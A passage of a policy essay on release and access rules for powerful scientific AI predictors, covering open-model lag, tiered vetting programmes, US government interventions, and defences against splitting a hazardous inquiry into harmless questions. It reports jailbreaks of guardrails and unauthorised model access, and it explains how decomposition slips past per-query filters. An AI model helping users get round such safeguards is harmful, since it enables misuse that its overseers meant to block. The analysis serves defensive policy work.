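The true lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, which would turn four months into nearly eight. This fits LawZero's finding that the scores of most open models it tried fell after a little fine-tuning. The measured lag also describes only the past, and AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber ability that two closed models made in April 2026. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3,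 the strongest open model so far on offensive cyber tasks, and it still trailed the leading US models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

These figures may not carry over to a scientific predictor. Several companies publish similar language models, so a comparable model usually follows quickly, but nobody has yet built a full-scale Scientist AI. If training one from scratch costs billions and few organisations want to publish the result, the lag could be years. A predictor trained on private laboratory data would be even harder to match.

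The lag could also be very short. If LawZero's cheaper plan of fine-tuning an existing open model works well, others could copy it within weeks of seeing it succeed. An open model that is excellent at toxicology but poor at physics and history would also be enough to make withholding the predictor's weights pointless for toxicological hazards. AISI says its cyber results permit no inference about other abilities, and the same caution applies to Epoch's general index.

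### Release rules for a vaccine predictor

Suppose a nonprofit has trained a predictor that is excellent at both vaccine design and pathogen biology. A vaccine designer would want to know which parts of a virus the immune system recognises and how the virus might change to escape it, and so would someone planning to cause an epidemic. The nonprofit could follow any of five release rules.

A capability threshold requires extra precautions once a model reaches a certain level, so its usefulness depends on what it measures. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for each unit of data. By that rule, Evo 2, with 40 billion weights and about 9 trillion letters of DNA, would have taken about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, a fifth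 of the threshold. A dangerous biology model could easily stay below that limit. A threshold based on autonomy would also fail to cover such a model, because the predictor only answers questions.

Toh and Jain avoid both mistakes by rating a system on its capability, its autonomy, the field it works in, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating determines who may have access. The vaccine predictor would rate lowest on autonomy, but its ability in pathogen biology would put it in the top tier, where they allow no public downloads. This is the right result for safety, but it also withholds the vaccine knowledge. Özcan and colleagues would permit release if the owner could show credible evidence that the risks are under control. Because the file contains no guardrail, that evidence would have to show that the weights lack dangerous knowledge or that society has good defences against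 it.

Under staged release, the owner begins with a weaker version or a small group of users and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This works for problems that appear often, such as wrong answers about vaccine doses, but it reveals little about rare catastrophes. If open release carried a 2% chance of a serious attack each year, there would be a 98% chance of no attack in the first year, so a year without one would be little reassurance. The owner can still learn a lot from the early stages while the model stays hosted, but cannot reverse publishing the weights.

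Delaying release gives defenders time to use the model before everyone else gets it. Anthropic did something similar with hosted access when it first offered its Mythos model to a group of key partners so they could secure important software. Vaccine teams could likewise use the hosted predictor to prepare for the most threatening families of viruses. But unlike a software repair, which removes a known flaw, a vaccine against one virus leaves an attacker free to choose a different one later. A fixed six-month delay would therefore achieve little. It would make more sense to wait for particular defences, such as vaccines that work against whole families of viruses and factories that can produce them quickly, though a competing open-weight model might be released first.

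The nonprofit could instead release only narrow models. A vaccine-design model without pathogen biology would probably perform poorly, because the two fields share so much knowledge. Evo 2's developers faced a similar loss in performance when they excluded viruses that infect humans from its training data. But a model that only predicts whether a finished vaccine will survive without refrigeration needs little information about how viruses spread, and it would help clinics in hot countries. Releasing only models like this would leave out the hardest part of vaccine design but make some of the benefit available to everyone.

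The simplest rule is never to release weights above a set level, whatever the owner promises or rivals do. A series of small additions cannot weaken this rule, and it is harder to argue away under commercial pressure. For the vaccine predictor, it would mean permanent hosted access for approved scientists. Its main fault is that it would still apply after other developers had published equally capable models, when withholding this one would protect nobody and would deprive researchers of the benefits of having the file.

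The nonprofit should probably keep the weights private, give vaccine teams hosted access and publish narrow models for tasks such as storage and manufacture. It should also review the decision at fixed intervals, because rival open models and better defences can both reduce the risk that release would add.

### The US government steps in

In June 2026 the US government began to intervene in the release of frontier models. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) reported that the president signed an executive order on 2 June. According to the law firm Taft's summary, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners. A classified test of cyber abilities would determine which models the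 scheme covers. The order explicitly does not create a mandatory licence.

Ten days later the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed the Commerce Department sent it by letter.

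Fable 5 is a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reported for CNN that the government acted after Amazon said it had found a way around those guardrails. Anthropic responded with an argument about marginal risk, saying that the demonstration it had seen revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

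In late June the Commerce Department let selected organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls* adds that Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity and work with the government on security, and that the department kept the right to reimpose restrictions.

OpenAI had meanwhile begun a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that OpenAI restricted access to a small group of partners at the government's request and told the government who they were. OpenAI did not want such a process to become the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. According to the security newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026),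 the White House cleared a wider release on 8 July and OpenAI launched the model publicly the next day. It also reported that AISI had found ways round the model's cyber safeguards, often within hours.

The government could restrict these models and then widen access only because the companies still held the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The US government has not banned Chinese open models, and by October 2026 it had not put their developers on its trade blacklist over allegations that they had copied American models. It has instead used procurement bans, technical defences and support for American competitors, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026).

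The June executive order might not apply to the vaccine predictor, because the order's test concerns cyber abilities and the danger from this model would come from its biological abilities.

### Control by several governments

The June directive also shows the risk of depending on one government. A vaccine laboratory in Lisbon that relied on Fable 5 would have lost access in an evening, without a hearing and for reasons unrelated to vaccines. Open weights would have protected the laboratory from that decision. Bengio is also worried about concentrated power but proposes a different solution.

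Bengio told 80,000 Hours that companies and countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma. Each would be better off if all of them were careful, but each gains an advantage by cutting corners, whatever the others do. He thinks a coalition of governments could escape this by developing advanced AI together under a treaty, with inspections so that members would not have to trust one another. Companies could take part, but governments would make the final decisions. If ten governments shared control, one that turned bad could not simply take over. Ideally, the coalition would start with democracies that agree on a common purpose and eventually admit the rest of the world.

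Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, was not convinced that this would be safer than leaving a company in charge. He objected that twenty governments could work together to oppress everyone else, or one of them could seize the system. Their leaders could also turn it against their own citizens, whereas a company has no army. Bengio answered that the treaty would have to state the mission and each country's commitments clearly, and he conceded that nothing guarantees success.

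Wiblin's objections are strong, but they apply to any arrangement in which someone controls a powerful model. Releasing the weights avoids the problem only by giving up control over misuse as well. A coalition could address much of the concern about power while keeping the guardrail, because a country with a vote on access needs its own copy less. For example, the treaty could let any member suspend the service for a few days in an emergency, but require a majority to cut off another member's scientists for longer.

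A slow-moving coalition would also have to compete with companies that can act without a vote. Bengio thinks middle-sized countries could gain bargaining power by developing a safer kind of AI that the leading companies have neglected, but that depends on the Scientist AI working as he hopes. Countries outside the coalition would still have no say over who may use the model, and the argument for open weights would be as strong for them as before.

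## Tiers of access and the vetting of users

Whoever controls a hosted model, whether a company or a coalition of governments, has to decide what each user may ask it. If all users face the same guardrail, it will either be strict enough for anonymous users and block much of what a toxicologist needs for her work, or be loose enough to help a poisoner. A tiered scheme sorts users into groups with different safeguards. Anyone may join the lowest tier, and the owner vets people who apply to the higher ones.

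Vetting usually covers identity, institution and purpose. A passport check makes it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but it doesn't reveal their intentions. A confirmed university post shows that somebody hired the applicant and supervises the work. A project description lets a reviewer ask whether the work needs the restricted abilities.

Some schemes also consider biosafety, the precautions a laboratory takes against accidents and escapes. OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting access through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. According to Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, many companies that make DNA to order ask for a biosafety officer's signature when a customer orders a sequence that resembles part of a pathogen or toxin.

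A higher tier can give users a more capable model, fewer refusals or a different form of access. For example, Google DeepMind lets anyone query a hosted version of AlphaFold 3, but only users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation can download its weights.

### Tiers in a predictor's guardrail

The owner of a Scientist AI could create tiers of access by raising the guardrail's threshold α for vetted users. It could also keep one threshold and tell the Predictor who is asking, since the same answer should be less dangerous when given to a verified vaccine researcher. Whether the second method works depends on how the owner defines the harmful event H.

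Suppose H is "this user poisons someone". For an anonymous user, the Predictor estimates the chance at 0.1% if the system does not answer and 0.3% if it does. Suppose a vetted user is one-tenth as likely to poison someone, so the figures fall to 0.01% and 0.03%. The answer triples the risk in both cases, so Δ is about 1.1 for both users and the guardrail treats them the same.

If H is "someone in this country commits such a poisoning this year", most of the risk comes from other people. The answer might then raise the risk from 1% to 1.2% for the anonymous user and from 1% to 1.02% for the vetted one. Δ is about 0.18 for the anonymous user and 0.02 for the vetted one, so a threshold of 0.1 would separate them. An owner who wants vetting to make a difference must either define H broadly or set a threshold for each tier. Separate thresholds are probably better, because an auditor can read the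 numbers and ask who chose them.

### OpenAI's trusted access programmes

OpenAI runs separate programmes for computer security and biology. The security programme, Daybreak, is for people who defend computer systems, and its tiers mainly determine how often a model refuses. OpenAI describes them on its help pages:

| Access | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | No application needed | Ordinary safeguards |
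| Daybreak Blue | Adults, organisations and governments | Fewer refusals on models such as GPT-6 Sol, for work such as analysing malware |
| Daybreak Red | Approved organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Astra, and use of the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Red organisations that pass a separate review | The newer specialised model |

Ordinary customers can use GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models, but it refuses more of their security requests. Blue users get the same refusals as ordinary customers unless their organisation has Red approval. For the later GPT-6.2 Astra, the user needs Red access as well. Some refusals remain even with Red access, and no customer may resell access or build it into a product for outsiders.

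Individuals go through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check like those banks use, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to open the account. Organisations describe their security work and the people who will use the model. OpenAI concedes in *Request Daybreak Access* that these measures are "not expected to prevent all potential misuse", and it also relies on its other safeguards.

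In biology, OpenAI restricts a whole family of models. It launched GPT-Rosalind, a language model for life sciences research, in April 2026 for approved companies in the United States, and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide that September. Applicants must do legitimate research with clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved staff, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

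OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes two tiers of access. Discovery covers everyday work such as reviewing literature and planning experiments. Research adds the newest model for frontier biology. An organisation with Discovery access must pass another review to move up to Research, where OpenAI monitors users less strictly. That makes sense if OpenAI knows more about the organisations it has admitted to Research, but it also means that a bad actor who reaches that tier faces less scrutiny.

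Organisations that only want fewer restrictions on OpenAI's general models can apply through the company's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. The research must fit the institution's mission.

ChatGPT for Academic Researchers gives scientists free access to models that other customers pay for. OpenAI plans to reach 100,000 researchers through 2027, according to *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*. Applicants must show an academic affiliation and an active research record, but OpenAI does not promise them fewer refusals. GPT-Rosalind has its own academic plan with a separate application. The free offer is smaller for grants approved after mid-November 2026. Early members could invite up to four collaborators, while *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* lists three seats on the cheaper Plus plan for up to 12 months for the later grants.

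### Losing access and paying for misuse

Approval lasts only while the user meets the conditions. An individual Daybreak member who turns off the required account security can lose access, and must then verify their identity again and reapply, with no guarantee of approval. OpenAI also removed some Blue users because of a fault in its verification process. It apologised, but they had to reapply under the current rules.

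OpenAI can suspend a biology customer whenever it thinks this necessary, without a refund. This lets it act before it has proof, for example to stop a suspected poisoner from asking more questions, but it is hard on a laboratory that has built two years of work around the model. Customers must also report any change in the information they gave OpenAI, and must report suspected misuse within 24 hours.

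The customer also takes on most of the financial risk. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum* makes an organisation responsible for everything anyone does with its approved credentials. If someone uses them in breach of the terms and OpenAI has to pay a third party as a result, the organisation must reimburse OpenAI, and the usual limits on the organisation's liability do not apply. Government bodies are exempt if the law forbids them from accepting such a clause.

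This promise settles whether OpenAI or its customer pays, but an injured third party never agreed to it and could still try to sue either of them. An unlimited promise gives a large university a strong reason to supervise its staff, but it may deter a small laboratory with a careful lawyer from applying.

### Anthropic's Mythos and Fable

In April 2026, Anthropic initially offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, only to selected partners because it considered the model too dangerous for the public. That month, OpenAI released its comparable GPT-5.5 to everyone, with safeguards meant to block dangerous requests from people it had not vetted.

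The second approach serves far more people but depends on those safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's testers took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI could not properly test the final version.

Anthropic later moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 28 May it said that better safeguards would soon allow it to offer models of this strength to all customers, as Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reported. In June it offered one model under two names, Fable 5 with extra guardrails for the public and Mythos 5 for approved users. Amazon found a way round Fable's guardrails before the government ordered Anthropic to suspend access. This showed the weakness of the arrangement, because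 someone who gets past the guardrails on the public version can use some of the restricted abilities without applying for them.

People can also get around restrictions on a whole model. In April, people Anthropic had not approved used Mythos Preview, reportedly through an outside company that worked with Anthropic. Anthropic could still cut off this unauthorised use, which Quiroz-Gutierrez described, because the model was on its own servers. Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim, took the incident as evidence that Anthropic's security was not good enough to protect dangerous abilities.

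A model owner that approves a partner also trusts that partner's employees, contractors and suppliers, most of whom it will never meet. If 50 organisations each give 40 people access, 2,000 people can use the model, and a shared password or a careless contractor can add more. Tying access to named people and approved computers would help more than stricter vetting of the organisations, which would not solve this problem. OpenAI does some of this for GPT-6 Cyber by accepting API requests only from approved internet addresses.

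### Managed access to biological tools

Most biological AI tools come from academic groups that have no security department or sales staff to vet customers. Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework is meant for these developers too, and it sorts tools into four levels by how much they could help someone cause harm. Its requirements are lighter for people who use a tool through an API than for people who receive the full model.

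| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | General model of protein or DNA sequences, not tested by experiment | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
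| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and new experiments on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

In the lightest check, a developer confirms a user's email address or phone number and a link to a relevant institution or group. To confirm that the user has a reason for access, the developer might also hold a video call or look at an identity document, then check for publications or other ties to the scientific community. Confirming a specific project requires evidence such as a grant, or a conversation with a colleague who knows the plans.

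Carter and Butchello would assign a higher level to a tool that was trained on new experimental data, can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or works across many organisms. A general scientific predictor would probably meet the last condition and might meet all three. The framework would still let some people download a level 4 model if they promised not to share it. This policy is hard to defend for a powerful predictor, given that Meta's first Llama model reached the public about a week after approved researchers received it. Carter and Butchello also mention protected computers that let approved users work with the weights but not export them, which would be safer.

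Vetting takes staff, and a university group may lose the one person who knew how to do it. Carter and Butchello therefore want shared platforms to host tools and check users for many developers. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccine development, plans such a scheme for its own platform. CEPI would set access by the risk of each tool or dataset and serve researchers, health officials and vaccine makers worldwide. Jaime Yassif of NTI has announced more precise risk tiers and a platform to demonstrate managed access. Yassif described both as next steps, so there is little experience yet of how well the framework works.

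### Ten malicious applicants in 100,000

Any vetting scheme has to find a very small number of malicious people among a great many honest ones. Suppose 100,000 people apply for the restricted tier of a predictor and 10 of them are malicious. The owner's check flags 90% of the malicious applicants and 2% of the honest ones:

Malicious applicants flagged: 10 × 0.90 = 9

Honest applicants flagged: 99,990 × 0.02 ≈ 2,000

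One malicious applicant gets in. Of the roughly 2,009 applicants flagged, 9 are malicious, or about 0.45%, so a flagged applicant is almost certainly honest. An owner who rejects everyone flagged turns away about 222 honest applicants for every malicious one.

That could be worth it if a single poisoner might kill thousands, but the owner can also check the flagged applicants again. At an hour per applicant, this would take one reviewer about a year. If the second check has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it would clear all but about 40 of the honest applicants, but also about one of the nine malicious ones. The owner would then wrongly reject about 40 people instead of 2,000, and admit two malicious users instead of one.

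Reducing the number of people who need vetting helps more. If only 1,000 people need the restricted tier, and all 10 malicious applicants are among them, the same check flags 9 malicious and about 20 honest applicants. Nearly a third of the flags are then correct, and a reviewer can examine them all in a week.

A guardrail that blocks too much ordinary science drives people with harmless questions into the queue for vetting. *Codex becoming unusable for biology and bioinf research?*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, describes a user being blocked while debugging code and summarising results, and being told to apply for trusted access. Another post, *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, describes similar trouble with teaching and genome analysis. Two complaints cannot show how common the problem is, but better guardrails would help these users more than faster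 vetting.

The 90% in the example is a guess, and a real owner would struggle to measure the true figure because it may never learn which of the people it admitted were malicious. The figure also assumes that each person applies once. Someone with a 10% chance of passing has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven independent attempts (1 − 0.9⁷). Identity checks matter mainly because they make it hard to pose as seven different people. OpenAI won't tell rejected Daybreak applicants which check they failed, and this also makes it harder to learn by trial and error what gets through. But it means an honest applicant can't correct a mistake.

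OpenAI's academic programme also plans for 100,000 members, but it can vet them less strictly. If membership unlocks no restricted abilities, a malicious member gains little more than a free subscription.

### Who gets turned away

An average error rate of 2% can hide large differences between groups of applicants. Suppose 10,000 of the 100,000 honest applicants work at places the reviewers have never heard of, and the check flags 11% of them but only 1% of the rest. It still flags about 2,000 honest applicants in total, but a scientist at an unfamiliar institute is 11 times as likely to be flagged as one at a famous university.

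Carter and Butchello acknowledge this danger, writing that measures of legitimacy often favour established, well-funded institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. Some of OpenAI's rules exclude people before anyone assesses them, however good their reasons for wanting access. Daybreak is unavailable in some regions, individuals cannot apply for Red, and the academic plan for GPT-Rosalind accepts only laboratories at American universities.

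The best reply is that without managed access, there would often be no access at all. An open model helps only people with the computers and skill to run it, whereas people can use a hosted API from a cheap laptop. For this reason, Carter and Butchello argue that an API can make access fairer, provided it is free or cheap for those who need it. This argument is convincing for a level 2 tool, which everyone may use through an API. It applies less to a researcher in Nairobi who wants a level 4 tool and has no grant, institution or published papers.

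Applicants without a well-known employer could offer other evidence. Carter and Butchello would accept membership of a relevant group, a conference record or a reasonable explanation, and one of the experts they interviewed wanted a person to make these judgements instead of an automated check. An owner could also let established scientists vouch for newcomers, and publish rejection rates by country so that outsiders could spot a pattern like the one above. The published rates would be needed even with human reviewers, who have prejudices of their own.

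Some scientists may not want to identify themselves. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees pointed out researchers may fear losing their funding or facing intimidation because of the subjects they study. A government-run platform would make these fears worse, and foreign users might have trouble joining one run by the United States. An independent body could verify users and give the model's owner only a code number and a tier for each user, then reveal a name if there were good evidence of misuse. The owner would know less about its users but could still revoke a code.

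### Who decides what counts as good science

Vetting also lets the owner influence which research happens. The public-benefit test for GPT-Rosalind requires OpenAI to judge which scientific problems deserve attention, although OpenAI writes that its strategy is not to do this. That may be true of its academic programme. A company could also favour its customers over its critics when granting access, and outsiders would have trouble telling whether safety was the reason.

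Transformer reported that central banks and intelligence agencies outside the United States also felt disadvantaged when Anthropic limited Mythos to American organisations and Britain's AISI. IBTimes UK's *Experts Warn OpenAI's Free AI for 100,000 Scientists Is a Quiet Land Grab* reports criticism from unnamed analysts that even free access makes scientists depend on a single company. This criticism is weaker while scientists can switch to competing models, but it would be much stronger for a Scientist AI that only one organisation could afford to train.

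A model's owner has to refuse some people access, and it has information about misuse that outsiders lack, but it does not have to be the only judge. It could set the safety requirements and let a separate panel of scientists from several countries hear appeals, with a deadline for each decision. The owner could still suspend someone immediately in an emergency. The panel would review the suspension afterwards, and would need to see the owner's evidence to do so properly.

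### People who pass every check

Vetting works best against outsiders with a poor cover story, but some of the most dangerous people are insiders. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory, sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He died in 2008 before standing trial, and a National Research Council panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker had a real identity, a respected employer and a legitimate project, and any of the schemes described here would probably have admitted him to its highest tier.

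Defenders of vetting can reply that such a person already has the knowledge and materials, so the model adds little, though a good predictor could still supply a missing answer. A stronger reply is that institutions can watch their own staff in ways a distant company cannot. OpenAI's biology terms ask customers to confirm that they have misconduct reporting, regular access reviews, background checks where appropriate and a named person responsible for insider threats. Colleagues may also notice that someone is angry or working strange hours, though in a small laboratory the person responsible for insider threats may be the one misusing the model.

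The owner can also limit what each approval covers. A toxicologist who studies snake venom could get a looser threshold for venom and the ordinary one for everything else. If she wanted to ask about nerve agents, she would have to submit a new project for approval, and a colleague would have to confirm it. This would restrict an insider whose plan lies outside their own field, but one whose plan falls within it would ask much the same questions as an honest colleague, and the owner might not notice a difference in the record of those questions.

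## Query logs and hazardous inquiries divided into harmless questions

An owner who searches the query records for a malicious insider may find only questions that look harmless, because the insider can divide a hazardous inquiry into such questions and then put the answers together. This is called decomposition. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines it as a set of requests that together are enough to achieve a harmful aim, although no single request is.

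When someone disguises a forbidden request as research for a novel, the forbidden content still has to appear in the reply, where a filter has a chance of catching it. No reply contains that content if the request is divided into harmless questions. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han et al., 2024) distinguishes a security adversary, who tries to force out a forbidden reply, from an inferential adversary, who works out forbidden knowledge from permitted replies. Making a model impossible to trick would defeat the security adversary but not the inferential adversary, who doesn't need to trick it.

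People can also divide an inquiry without trying to hide anything. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) cites the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. He had asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Many people who only wanted to celebrate New Year's Eve must have asked the same question.

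### Harm that belongs to a set of answers

Suppose a safe opens with a single secret digit, 3. Its owner writes a random digit, 7, on one card and 6 on another, because 7 plus 6 is 13, which ends in 3. Either card alone leaves all ten codes equally likely, so checking each card separately would find nothing harmful, but anyone who reads both can open the safe.

More often, each answer helps a little. Suppose the guardrail blocks any answer that adds 0.5 or more to the log-odds of harm, and a user asks twenty questions whose answers each add 0.2 to the log-odds that a dangerous project succeeds. The project starts with a 1-in-1,000 chance:

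Before the first answer: log-odds of −6.91, a chance of 0.1%

After the twentieth: −6.91 + (20 × 0.2) = −2.91, a chance of about 5%

Every answer passes, yet together they raise the chance of success about fiftyfold. The guardrail would have blocked a single answer that added 4.0.

This calculation assumes that the contributions are additive, but some answers overlap. If half the answers only repeated what the others had established, the total would be 2.0 and the chance of success about 0.7%. Other answers are useful only together, as the two cards are, so the entire contribution could come with the twentieth answer.

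The guardrail makes no mistake in the example, because every estimate of 0.2 is correct and every release follows the rule. Bengio and colleagues consider sets of queries that together make a harm possible, but the scaffold must identify which queries belong to such a set before it can check the set.

The Predictor is stateless, so it receives a user's twentieth question without the previous nineteen unless the scaffold attaches them. Statelessness hinders hidden plans, but it also means that any record of a user's inquiry has to be kept in a log outside the model.

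Attaching the history is not enough, because the rule compares releasing the current answer with withholding it. A Predictor that knew the user already had nineteen answers could correctly estimate that the twentieth would add only 0.2. It might foresee the later questions and count some of their risk against the first answer, but an innocent-looking start gives it little to go on. The scaffold needs to compare the present situation with one in which the user never received any of the answers:

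total = log-odds of Q(H | c, release every answer so far and this one) − log-odds of Q(H | c, release none of them)

In the example, this total reaches 0.6 at the third question. A limit of 0.5 would stop the inquiry there, when the chance of success is still about 0.15%. The formula also handles answers that overlap or complete one another, since the Predictor evaluates them together.

### What databases teach about combined answers

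Statistical offices have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. They want to publish facts about groups without revealing facts about individuals, and they call the methods for doing so inference control. Suppose a company database answers questions only about groups of ten or more people. It gives the total pay of all 11 employees as £550,000, and the total for the ten other than the director as £430,000. Both answers obey the rule, but subtraction shows that the director earns £120,000.

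The owner of a salary database could record each user's queries and refuse any whose answer, combined with earlier ones, would reveal an individual's pay. Checking becomes slower as the record grows, and it fails if two users share their answers. But the database's owner knows which facts are secret and can calculate what a set of totals would reveal, while the owner of a predictor has no complete list of the ways to make a new poison.

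Another approach, differential privacy, adds random noise to published figures. The noise is large enough that including or omitting one person changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy loss. A release with a loss of 0.2 could raise an observer's odds that a particular person is in the data by a factor of up to about 1.22. Losses add up across releases, so twenty such releases have a combined loss of at most 4.0 and could raise those odds by a factor of up to about 55 (e⁴).

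The arithmetic is the same as in the guardrail example, but here 4.0 is a proven ceiling because the statisticians chose the noise to guarantee it. A guardrail has no such guarantee, and the answers it allows can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. With a proven ceiling, an agency can fix a total privacy budget in advance and divide it among its publications, as the US Census Bureau did for the 2020 census.

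Glukhov and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. They measure how much a set of replies helps someone answer a forbidden question:

leakage = p(after) × ln[p(after) ÷ p(before)]

Here p is the probability the person assigns to the correct answer, before and after reading the replies. If it rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 1.98. If it rises from 0.1% to 0.9%, the increase is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the person still has almost no idea of the answer.

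They then consider a safeguard with no memory of earlier questions that limits the expected leakage from each reply to ε. They prove that k replies can leak at most kε plus a term for the dependence between replies. In the example of the safe, each card alone leaks nothing, so the extra term accounts for the whole code. The term disappears under some conditions, for example if a fixed rule determines every reply from a single true value.

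### The price in usefulness

Glukhov and colleagues describe a safeguard that could enforce such a limit by returning an empty reply at random. It gives the real reply with probability t, which is ε, the average leakage allowed per reply, divided by the most that any single reply could leak. Suppose that maximum is 2.0, and the owner wants twenty replies to leak no more than 2.0 in total, ignoring any dependence between them. Each reply may then leak 0.1 on average, so t is 0.05. Honest and dishonest users alike would get answers to about one question in twenty.

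A broader theorem bounds what an honest user can learn through any safeguard that limits leakage in this way. The bound is low when the user's question is close to the forbidden one, unless the replies mainly support harmless conclusions. A bridge engineer could therefore lose very little useful information, while a toxicologist studying how a nerve agent damages the body could lose a great deal. Vetting can reduce this loss by letting the owner set a higher leakage limit for the toxicologist.

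These results explain why the trade-off exists, but they don't give an owner a usable setting. To calculate t, the owner would have to find the worst leakage over every possible question and everything an attacker might already know, which nobody can do for a large model. The theory also doesn't determine which questions to forbid, so someone has to specify them, just as the designers of a Scientist AI have to specify H.

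### Account histories and risk budgets

The obvious defence is to keep each account's query history and examine it as a whole. Brown and colleagues tested this in 2025 with language models and simulated users. They took difficult biology questions that leading models refuse, split them into smaller questions, and labelled those harmful. For the harmless group, they split biology questions that the same models answer.

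Each monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful item above a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. An off-the-shelf filter that judged one question at a time scored 0.60 on divided questions and 0.71 on disguised ones. Training it on examples of each raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.89.

The researchers next gave each simulated user a history of 10 to 400 queries. Their system kept the 30 most suspicious, so that early warning signs would not be lost in a long history, and a language model assessed them together. A large model's score rose from 0.71 to 0.86. The smaller, specially trained filter improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, probably because it was worse at reasoning about many questions at once. A score of 0.86 means the monitor would still rank an honest user as more suspicious than a harmful one about one time in seven.

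An owner could give each user a cumulative risk budget. For a Scientist AI, the scaffold would record the user's total excess log-odds of harm and, once the budget ran out, withhold any answer that would add to it. A user who had reached the limit for one toxin could still get answers to unrelated questions, such as those about bridges.

Ordinary science also proceeds by small questions. A doctoral student who studies liver damage might ask 500 in a year. If the guardrail overestimated the risk of each answer by 0.01, a simple running sum would reach 5.0, more than the dangerous inquiry in the earlier example. Judging all the answers together should avoid this error. But the Predictor accepts only queries of limited length, so the scaffold would have to select or summarise parts of a long history and might leave out the part that matters.

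It is also unclear when a budget should refill. A monthly allowance would only slow down a patient poisoner, who would retain what they learned in earlier months, but a budget that never refilled would eventually lock out productive scientists. Separate budgets for separate hazards would help, with a larger allowance for a project that reviewers have approved. The student could then study liver damage for an entire career without using up an allowance meant for explosives.

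### Linking accounts and providers

An account history works only if the owner can link questions to the person who asked them. Identity checks let the owner give each person one budget, however many accounts they open. But colleagues share answers, and twenty members of a laboratory might each ask one of the twenty questions. The owner may miss the connection if each member has a separate budget, but with a shared budget, honest colleagues use up each other's allowance. A budget for each approved project seems the fairest compromise, because it covers the people who will combine the answers.

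Monitoring can also link related questions even when the askers' identities are unknown. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system that gives each new request a suspicion score and groups it with similar requests from all accounts. When a group contains enough moderately suspicious requests, a language model is used to check whether the most suspicious ones, taken together, belong to a single campaign. This step is slow, but about 99% of requests never need it.

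The researchers tested the system on simulated traffic in which AI agents worked on computer-security tasks. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 65.8% of campaigns and wrongly refused something in 1.47% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor, which judges one conversation at a time, caught 55% at the same error rate. To catch 85%, the new system interrupted 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9% for the ordinary monitor. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, the new system caught between 81% and 87%, at error rates of 2.35% to 3.09%.

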